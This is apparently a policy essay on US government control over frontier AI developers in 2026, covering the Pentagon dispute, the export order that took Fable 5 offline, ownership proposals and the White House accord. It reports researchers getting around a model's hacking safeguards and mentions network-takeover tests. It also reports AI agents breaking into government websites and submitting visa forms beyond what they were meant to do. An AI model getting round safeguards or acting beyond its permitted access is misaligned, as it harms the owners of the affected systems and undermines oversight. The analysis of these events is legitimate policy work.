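The administration's defenders think the central issue is who commands the military. Like Ben Thompson, they reject a private veto. In April the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that operational control of the military belongs to the president and the Pentagon, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects that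 a supplier of critical technology creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

The best evidence for this view is Michael's testimony that, in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to its limits. People defending a city against incoming missiles should not have to wait for a software company's permission.

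However, the Pentagon had agreed to the limits, and it could have bought a model without them. Anthropic could not block an operation in progress, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage policy. The phrase "all lawful uses" also protects less than it appears to, because the executive branch largely decides for itself what the law allows in a classified programme.

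Anthropic's supporters see the episode as the kind of abuse that becomes likely when states take control of AI firms early. Some of them would normally side with the military or with Anthropic's competitors. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief for the company, as did employees of OpenAI and Google and 149 former judges. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, joined another. One exchange in court supports their fears. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether cancelling a contract solely to silence criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and he would not answer yes or no.

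These two views conflict less than they seem to because they concern different acts. The Pentagon should be free to choose a supplier that accepts its terms, and both courts agreed that it is. But that freedom does not entitle the government to try to ruin a supplier that declines. The ban on contractors went far beyond choosing a different vendor, and the government's own lawyers could find no law to support it.

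Officials easily put existing powers to a new use, which is the most troubling fact for the timing argument. Congress wrote both supply-chain laws with sabotage and malicious code in mind, and Hegseth applied them to an American company within a week of an argument over a contract. If legislators passed a broader power to subordinate AI developers early, for fear of decisive capability, officials could use it in similar disputes. Lin suspended the worst measures after 27 days, which limited the damage from the abuse. The damage would probably be greater if the government acted in secret, or if judges thought a leading AI model was too important to the war effort for them to interfere. The D.C. Circuit was already leaning toward that kind of deference in April, when it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply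 during an armed conflict.

Other developers have watched this, and some may now accept military uses they believe their models cannot perform safely. Others may stay out of classified work, and the government would then lose one of its best ways of learning what those companies can build.

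## The order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic turned down a contract term, so nobody learned whether it would obey a binding order that it thought was wrong. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent it such an order. Anthropic disputed the department's reasons but shut down its two best models the same evening.

### Released, withdrawn and released again

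Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that seemed to rule out such a step. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The signed order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could give government testers a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to pick "trusted partners" who would receive it early. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, three agencies had 60 days to devise classified tests of models' hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

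On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable went on general sale with safeguards that block most hacking-related requests. Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners who defend important software. The American and British governments reviewed Fable before its release, according to the think tank CEPA.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Officials say they first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get a pause. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to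 withdraw the model. Anthropic mentioned no such request in its accounts.

Anthropic received the letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept selling its older ones.

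On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign staff, and also allowed Anthropic's foreign staff to use it. The organisations comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

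In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. His letter set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

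According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), government testers will get early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Anthropic will assign staff to work with the testers and set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic says its new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests than before.

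### How a letter can put a model under export control

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this by publishing a rule that binds every seller. But it can send one company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that certain exports now need a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public notice or comment. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

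Few people have to agree to such a letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but BIS does not need their approval to impose a license requirement. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review (S&P Global, 2026).

Lutnick relied on two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

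The order could apply inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule exists because a foreign engineer who studies controlled designs in California can take the knowledge home without shipping anything. It doesn't apply to lawful permanent residents of the United States. A company may therefore need a license to let one of its own foreign researchers work on a controlled technology, even if it never sells that technology.

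This reasoning is fairly solid for a firm's staff, because those who handle a model's weights have access to the technology itself. It is weaker for customers, who send questions over the internet and receive answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

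Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might answer. Foreign labs can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on its replies, so access might eventually transfer the technology. But the regulations exempt the machine-readable form of a program from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggested that a dangerous answer might itself count as controlled technology. That theory would support a control on particular answers, but Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole. A risk from Chinese and Russian intelligence is also an odd reason to cut off Canadians. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted the controls.

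The government's legal position was therefore weakest against the ordinary users who lost access and strongest against foreign nationals working inside the firm. This difference matters for the timing argument, which is mainly about models a firm has not released.

### Why Anthropic obeyed

If the officials' account is right, Anthropic refused a request to withdraw Fable and then obeyed an order to do much the same thing. That would be unusually clear evidence that legal compulsion made the difference, since the company, the model and the complaint were the same in both cases. But the account was still unsettled for the four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June and asked whether he had first sought a voluntary pause.

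The threat of prosecution was probably the government's most important leverage over Anthropic. The company's executives live where federal agents can arrest them, and a company that openly broke export law could also lose the cloud providers that carry its models. Anthropic also needed to attract investors, and few would want shares in a company that was defying the government. Earlier that month it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

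Anthropic also lost fairly little by obeying. It could still sell Claude Opus 4.8, and it called the order a misunderstanding that it hoped to clear up soon. A company told to give up its best model permanently might have fought much harder, though probably in court.

The episode is strong evidence that in mid-2026 the American government could make a leading developer withdraw a product within hours. Like the Pentagon dispute, it provides little evidence about whether that power was declining.

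### If the model had been secret

If Anthropic had used Fable 5 only for its own research, Amazon's researchers could not have tested it, and officials would have had no report to act on. Even if officials had learned of the model some other way, they would have struggled to check that Anthropic had obeyed an order, because outsiders cannot easily see what a company's staff are running. On 12 June, by contrast, any customer could see that Fable 5 had gone.

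Some of the holds on the firm would also have disappeared, because a firm that no longer needed customers or new shareholders could ignore both. It would still have to fear prosecution and depend on rented computers. The Cairo Review says cloud companies may become a kind of regulator, since one of them raised the alarm about Fable. But the owner of a data centre can tell that a customer is using a lot of power without knowing what the customer's model can do.

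An export order would be a poor tool for controlling a frontier AI firm, even if officials knew everything. Lutnick restricted who could receive the models, but Anthropic could still train, and its American staff could still use what they had built. A firm with a secret model could comply fully with a similar order by moving its foreign researchers to other projects.

Such a ban would hurt the leading labs today because they depend heavily on foreign talent, and Rozenshtein pointed out that it might exclude the people needed to repair a model's safeguards. It would hurt less once AI did most of the research, because the rules define a foreign national as a person or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. To stop research inside the firm, the government would need a different power that covered training and internal use regardless of staff nationality.

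In another example with invented figures, officials have a 50% chance of learning about a hidden model in time. If they do, they have a 60% chance of being able to check whether the firm has stopped using it, and a firm they can check gives in 90% of the time. An order then works in about 27% of cases. Penalties harsh enough to make every such firm give in would raise this only to 30%, whereas a 90% chance of discovery would raise it to about 49%. On these assumptions, a state that wants to raise s1, the chance that late control succeeds, should spend money on inspectors and early access before it seeks heavier punishments.

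### The case against Fable, and the price of acting on it

Lutnick named a risk but gave Anthropic no written evidence for it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that evening, said officials had verbally described one narrow technique. The company later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code.

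Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated in a letter they signed. Anthropic said the government's own testers judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Sacks, however, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on an official assessment of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". Without seeing that assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether officials overreacted or knew something Anthropic did not.

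Politics may also have played a part. Pete Hegseth, whose department was still fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. But two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, which they would have had little reason to do if they only wanted to punish Anthropic. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic's marketing, saying the company had kept describing its models as dangerous and a government eventually believed it.

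Most American users probably lost little, since they could switch to an older model for 18 days. Security teams lost more, because they had been using the best available tool to find flaws before attackers did. The government could at least reverse its decision quickly, as Collingridge would have wanted.

The order's lasting harm may be abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. They conclude that a state without its own frontier developer now depends for part of its cyber defence on something Washington can withdraw within days. Kohli (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, reached the same conclusion about India. The legal scholar Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, replied that Europeans should not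 see the order as a deliberate weapon against allies. He may well be right about the intention, but an ally planning its defences must also consider what Washington could do next time.

Few of these countries can afford to train a frontier model, but they can download one whose developer has published the weights, and the American government cannot recall the copies. Many of the best such models are Chinese. In July, British and American testers measured how far one of them, Kimi K3, could get in taking over a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. A hospital or ministry that fears another shutdown might accept that large gap. Each such order could therefore reduce Washington's influence over the AI that the rest of the world uses.

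Anthropic accepted that the government should have the power to block unsafe models. On 10 June, two days before the letter, Amodei had called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. He wanted the government to be able to block models that failed, with safeguards against political favouritism. In its statement on the shutdown, Anthropic again accepted a power to block unsafe releases, if a statute made the process transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts".

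Anthropic's position leaves less to argue about than the quarrel suggests, although a company can easily support a hypothetical law while objecting to the order in front of it. Both sides accepted conditional permission, the second rung of the ladder, but disagreed about who had to prove what. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), signed by two Democrats and two Republicans, asked what evidence Lutnick had, whether he had tested rival models to the same standard, what would make him lift the order and who would decide. Those questions could serve as an outline for a statute. A law that answered them in advance would make a mistaken order less likely and would probably delay a justified one by only a few days.

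A few days could be too long to wait if attackers were already using a stolen or badly guarded model. A statute could therefore let officials act at once but require them to give a court written reasons within, say, a week. Under that deadline, the government would have had to explain itself by 19 June, eleven days before it lifted the controls.

### How voluntary the voluntary scheme still is

The text of the executive order did not change, but developers have good reason to think that officials now expect early access. When a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI called its restricted release of GPT-5.6 a short-term step while it worked out a repeatable process with the administration. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives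 reportedly believe that officials now expect early access and constant consultation before any major launch.

This kind of expectation is weaker than a licensing law because a developer may legally decline to take part, though nobody knows what would happen to one that did. It is also harsher, because a developer that takes part gets no assurance in return. Anthropic had submitted Fable to American testers before the launch, and the government still forced it off the market three days after release. If cooperation doesn't protect a company, its main reason to cooperate is fear of another order, and a company that thought it could hide a model might decide that showing it to officials was riskier than hiding it.

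No second export order against an AI model had become public by late November 2026. That is only weak evidence that BIS has sent no others, because these letters are confidential. The public learned of the June order because a popular product went offline overnight. A letter about a model not yet on sale could easily have stayed secret.

In November, BIS used its export powers on AI again, this time through a published rule about chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that sellers now need a license to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that rents large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. BIS can also extend the requirement to a particular seller by letter. The rule took effect on 19 November, with 60 days for public comment.

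The same rule repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had already declined to enforce. The Diffusion Rule would have put the weights of advanced models on the published control list, where developers could have checked whether their models needed a license.

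## Public stakes in AI companies: would ownership bring control?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline without owning any shares in Anthropic. That same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump both suggested that the public should own part of the AI companies. Some ownership proposals aim mainly to share the industry's wealth, and others aim to let officials direct what the companies build. Only the second aim bears on the argument that states must take control before the firms grow too strong, because a government can collect dividends from a company that ignores its orders.

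### What each proposal would let the state decide

Senator Bernie Sanders wants public ownership to bring both wealth and control. On 18 June he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the Senate. It would take half the stock of every company that earns more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing hardware, advanced robotics or large models. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from the AI business. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a yearly payout of 5% would start at more than $1,000 for every American.

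The stock would carry full voting rights. A seven-member commission would cast the votes and appoint its own representatives to each company's board. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when that cost the shareholders money. Sanders says the American people "must have the ability to slow it down".

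Trump's idea is much vaguer. On 5 June he said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and make the public partners in the AI revolution. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already been pitching a government stake to officials in private, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The stake was reportedly about 5%, worth about $62 billion, or roughly $180 per American, at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in November.

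White House officials disagreed about what to do with any shares. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into savings accounts for children, while Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Both plans would share wealth, but neither would give officials a say in the training or release of AI models.

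The security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders would nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic only if the companies failed in the markets. They would turn the research teams into something like national laboratories, overseen by Congress, and run the data centres like electricity or water utilities. Public agencies would limit training runs based on cost and public benefit. Pay would fall to civil-service levels, and employees who objected could leave, which would make it even harder to keep staff after a takeover.

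The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants full nationalization without waiting for a failure. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs must not control. He also distrusts rules that the companies help write.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill appears to treat nationalization only as an option for officials to study. The idea seems to come from a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and draw up options for handling superintelligence, including nationalization.

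| Proposal | Shares wealth | Directs development | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Yes | Partly, through votes and board seats | No known progress beyond committee |
| Trump administration's stakes | Yes | No public plan to do so | No known deal |
| OpenAI's 5% stake | A little | No | No known deal |
| Schneier and Sanders | Yes, as a public service | Yes | Neither company has failed |
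| Ackerman | Not the main aim | Yes | An essay, with no bill behind it |
| Blackburn's draft | No | No, only a study of options | A draft |

Sanders's bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes large Democratic gains in the November elections and suggests that anger about AI helped. A new version might therefore get more support, but Trump could veto it. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found that no details of the administration's own plans were public as of July.

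### What a shareholder can stop

The owner of a non-voting share receives part of any dividend and can sell the share, but has no say over who runs the company. If the government held only such shares, it could ask the executives to stop a training run, or sell its shares, but it could not force them to stop. A 5% voting stake would give it little more control, because the other shareholders could outvote it.

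With exactly half the votes, Sanders's commission could block decisions but could not be sure of passing them. Suppose its directors hold half the seats on a board and propose stopping a training run that executives have already begun. If the other directors vote against them, the proposal fails and the run continues. But if the executives had needed board approval to start the run, the same tie would have prevented it.

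The commission's power over training would therefore depend on a rule that large runs need a board vote. Congress could add that rule to the bill, or it could pass a law requiring an official's approval for large runs, which wouldn't require owning the shares.

Half the votes would give the commission more control at a company with thousands of small shareholders, many of whom never vote, than at Anthropic. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. Sanders's bill would make the company issue the commission matching shares of every class, which would presumably give it as many votes as all other shareholders combined.

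A board seat would do more to reduce secrecy. Directors can normally see a company's internal records, so a government director could find out about a model that no customer had used. That would ease the concern in premise 3 of the timing argument, that officials will not see the danger coming. But the director would need technical advisers to understand the records, and inspectors could do the same job without the government owning a stake.

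One clause in the bill might prevent the slowdown that Sanders wants. It forbids the commission from using its votes at competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete. If the commission voted to pause training at OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day, the companies could argue that it had violated the clause. A pause at only one of them would be easier to defend in court but would give the other the lead.

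A government can also get a veto without owning much of a company. A "golden share" lets its holder block certain decisions, and Washington received one in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting Nippon Steel buy the company. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government block training runs above a given size, or the release of a model that failed a safety test. It would cost the government almost nothing, but the developer would have to agree to it or Congress would have to require it. Nippon Steel agreed because it needed the government's approval. A developer that needs permits, contracts or protection from foreign spies might accept similar terms today, but it would have less reason to once it could do without that help.

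### Owning a company and regulating it

If an order to stop training cut the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 20%, a government with no shares would lose only some future tax revenue. A government that owned 5% of the company would also lose $15 billion, and one that owned half would lose $150 billion. If the order covered the whole industry and every company lost 20%, Sanders's fund would shrink by $1.4 trillion, and the yearly payment to each American would fall from about $1,000 to about $800. Voters would notice the smaller payment but could not see the disaster the order had prevented.

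Some of this pressure is useful, because stopping a valuable product causes a real loss, and officials who bear none of it may act too readily. But the payments would make it hard for them to weigh that loss fairly, because every household would feel it at the next payment, while the danger is uncertain and may be years away.

The commission would also need the companies to produce cash. Under the bill, payouts must not require the fund to sell its shares, so most of the money would have to come from dividends. At a value of $1.5 trillion, the fund's half of Anthropic would have to yield $37.5 billion a year. The other shareholders would receive the same dividend per share, so the company would have to pay out $75 billion in total. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).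 Directors who had promised the public that money would have a strong reason to speed up the business. British ministers were in a similar position when they counted on the East India Company's annual payment to the Treasury.

A stake in a single developer also rewards the government for harming that developer's rivals. If Washington had owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic in February 2026, it would have stood to gain from the Pentagon's attempt to drive away Anthropic's customers. Sanders's bill largely avoids this problem by taking the same share of every large company, but the Trump administration invests one deal at a time. Lichtenberg reports that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates the administration already holds stakes in about 20 companies.

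### The price of waiting

Half of Anthropic would have cost about $9 billion at investors' valuations in early 2024, $190 billion in February 2026 and more than $480 billion in June. When its shares began trading on 19 November, the offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so half would have cost about $750 billion, about 80 times the early 2024 price. The shares rose 17% that day.

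Investors pay more for a developer as they become more confident that it will dominate its market, so a government that waits for evidence of a firm's power will pay more for its stake. The argument for acting early is based on much the same prospect of dominance.

A government that bought early could have invested in several labs. A 50% stake in each of ten labs valued like Anthropic in early 2024 would have cost about $93 billion in total, half the price of a 50% stake in Anthropic alone two years later. But an early stake shrinks as a company sells new shares to pay for computing power. To keep its 50%, the government would have had to put up half the money in every later funding round. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

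By November 2026, nobody could have bought control of Anthropic on the stock market at any price, because all the shares on sale to the public together carried only 49.9% of the votes on general matters. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* adds that the founders' voting power does not depend on how much of the company they own and will not shrink when it issues more shares. The founders set up this arrangement to protect the company's mission from investors, but it also means that a government could gain control only with the founders' consent or a new law.

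The listing may also make a late takeover less popular. Khaleej Times cites an estimate that index funds will have bought up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. These funds hold shares in every large company on behalf of ordinary savers, so millions of people will then lose a little money whenever an official restrains Anthropic, and some will complain to Congress.

Prices can fall too. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that in early October prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, but a month later some were considering $1.1 trillion. Schneier and Sanders's plan depends on a much larger fall. Buying a lab after such a fall would be cheap, but a lab that has run out of money is unlikely to be the one that can defy the state, though its models could still be dangerous in the hands of whoever bought them.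 Anthropic is not close to running out of money, since it raised more than $107 billion in the listing and related private sales. But it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so a collapse in demand could change its position quickly.

Under Sanders's tax, the government would pay nothing for its stake in a company, however valuable the company had become. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the fund, leaving the existing shareholders with half the company.

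The companies would almost certainly sue. Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone 1000 a month* (2026) describes the transfer as seizing property, and the Congressional Research Service says that companies or their shareholders may challenge it under the Constitution. They would argue that the transfer is a taking, which requires compensation, while the government would defend it as a tax, which Congress may impose without compensation. If a judge suspended the law during the case, the commission would have no votes. Even without a lawsuit, the tax would take effect only 90 days after the bill became law, by which time a fast takeoff could be nearly over.

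The tax would also not apply to a new developer that sold nothing and kept its models for its own use, which is close to the case where control would matter most. A company owes nothing until its AI sales pass $200 million.

### Who would control the directors?

Critics of public stakes fear that politicians would misuse them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalization would "accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward" and could end in Chinese-style social control. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, expects companies to use the government's directors to win contracts and keep out new competitors. It also thinks other directors might change their votes for fear of retaliation. Officials with this much influence could press a company to change how its models answer political questions, and a mandate as broad as "public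 safety" would give them an excuse.

In AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026), Sanders replies that the alternative is "giving unilateral and total power to a handful of multi-billionaires". His bill includes some protection against abuse. No more than four of the commission's seven members could belong to one party. The president could remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

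These safeguards have gaps. The president would choose commissioners from lists by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, who may both belong to his party. Four members of that party would be a majority of the commission, and through it they would cast half the votes at every leading developer. The American Action Forum points out that antitrust law generally bars a person from serving as a director of two competing companies, because competitors with shared directors may stop competing. Shared directors would also make rival developers less able to check anyone who tried to seize power with AI. A commission with people on every board could learn each company's secrets and discourage all of them from exposing the government's misuse of a model.

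Critics also expect public ownership to slow progress. Every time a company issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. When Anthropic sold 956 million shares in November, it would have owed the fund another 956 million. Investors would have paid less for each share, so the company would have raised less money for chips and research. Sanders might accept that, because he wants the power to slow AI down. But the tax would slow cancer research as well as hacking tools, and it would not apply to Chinese developers.

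Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, owns no more than 10% of any listed company. Supporters can answer that Norway wants a return on its savings, while Sanders also wants to influence what the companies do. If the aim is only to share the wealth, a fund could hold non-voting shares in every large developer without taking board seats. The fund's payments would still depend on the developers' share prices, so voters would have a reason to resist an order for the developers to stop.

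## The White House accord of September 2026, and proposals to restrain firms and governments together

A government director on a company's board can learn only what the company has noticed. In mid-2026, OpenAI did not notice when its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found the intrusions, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), a commentary sharply critical of both the labs and the White House.

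Another OpenAI agent broke into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later, it published its own reporting rules with a list of incidents that omitted this one.

Anthropic was more forthcoming, but not quick. In October it disclosed that between May and August a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department form. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

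These were small accidents at companies with no plan to defy anybody, but they support premise 3 of the timing argument, because officials who miss events like these could easily miss a developer approaching decisive capability. They give much weaker support to the conclusion that the state should take control. If the government had owned OpenAI, it still wouldn't have known about the intrusions into government websites, because the company didn't know about them either.

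Months before the July break-in at Hugging Face, some OpenAI employees warned managers that the company was not monitoring new models adequately during tests, according to a New York Times report that Görgen relays. The managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. The government would have learned more by giving such employees a protected way to reach officials than by owning a block of shares.

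### What the companies signed

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder among those who attended without signing. Their missing signatures matter because Microsoft and Amazon own many of the machines that run commercial models.

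Each signatory promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in hacking, biology and chemistry. It also promised to make sure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the accord's text as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, as would an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Both would report to an independent committee of the company's board, which would make sure that problems were fixed.

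Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Görgen objects that no public authority receives the companies' internal reports or can punish a company for ignoring them. The accord also provides for no common testing method or government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. House Speaker Mike Johnson talked of "consequences" for companies that broke the accord but didn't say what they would be.

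That is a little harsh. A court or a congressional committee can later demand an auditor's written report as evidence, and a company that has publicly promised to control its models will find it harder to claim that nobody is to blame for an intrusion. The accord also leaves room for later laws. But it would have done little for Australia, because OpenAI's duty under it would have been to tell its own board.

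The companies have since accepted some deadlines. On 3 December they met administration officials and agreed to form the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have the board committees review compliance by then.

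### The task force under Jay Clayton

Five days after the signing, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Trump wants the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer and securities regulator with no background in technology. He said in an interview that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). Clayton is therefore supposed to both oversee the developers and help them win.

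Within days of its creation, and after Anthropic's disclosure about the visa forms, the Force told developers that reporting incidents and repairing the harm were national security duties, not voluntary steps. It set out no way to check compliance and no penalty, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. On 15 October it held its first formal meeting and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, got the job of building a system for labs to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards).

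The meeting also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on hacking, biological risks and the control of models. According to the White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), participants did not discuss new laws or rules. The next day three federal agencies published practices, also voluntary, for handling incidents during training.

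Clayton has taken a tougher line than that. In a television interview on 17 October, he said that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat" and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the Force is considering mandatory reporting. Its charter, in the wording of Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, calls for improvements "under existing authorities", but those authorities may allow it to require reports. Clayton's lawyers could try to require incident reports under the Defense Production Act, as President Biden did for test results.

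On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force of its own to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. The task force must also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to its founding memorandum, quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecutors can punish a company for an intrusion only after it has happened and someone has discovered it.

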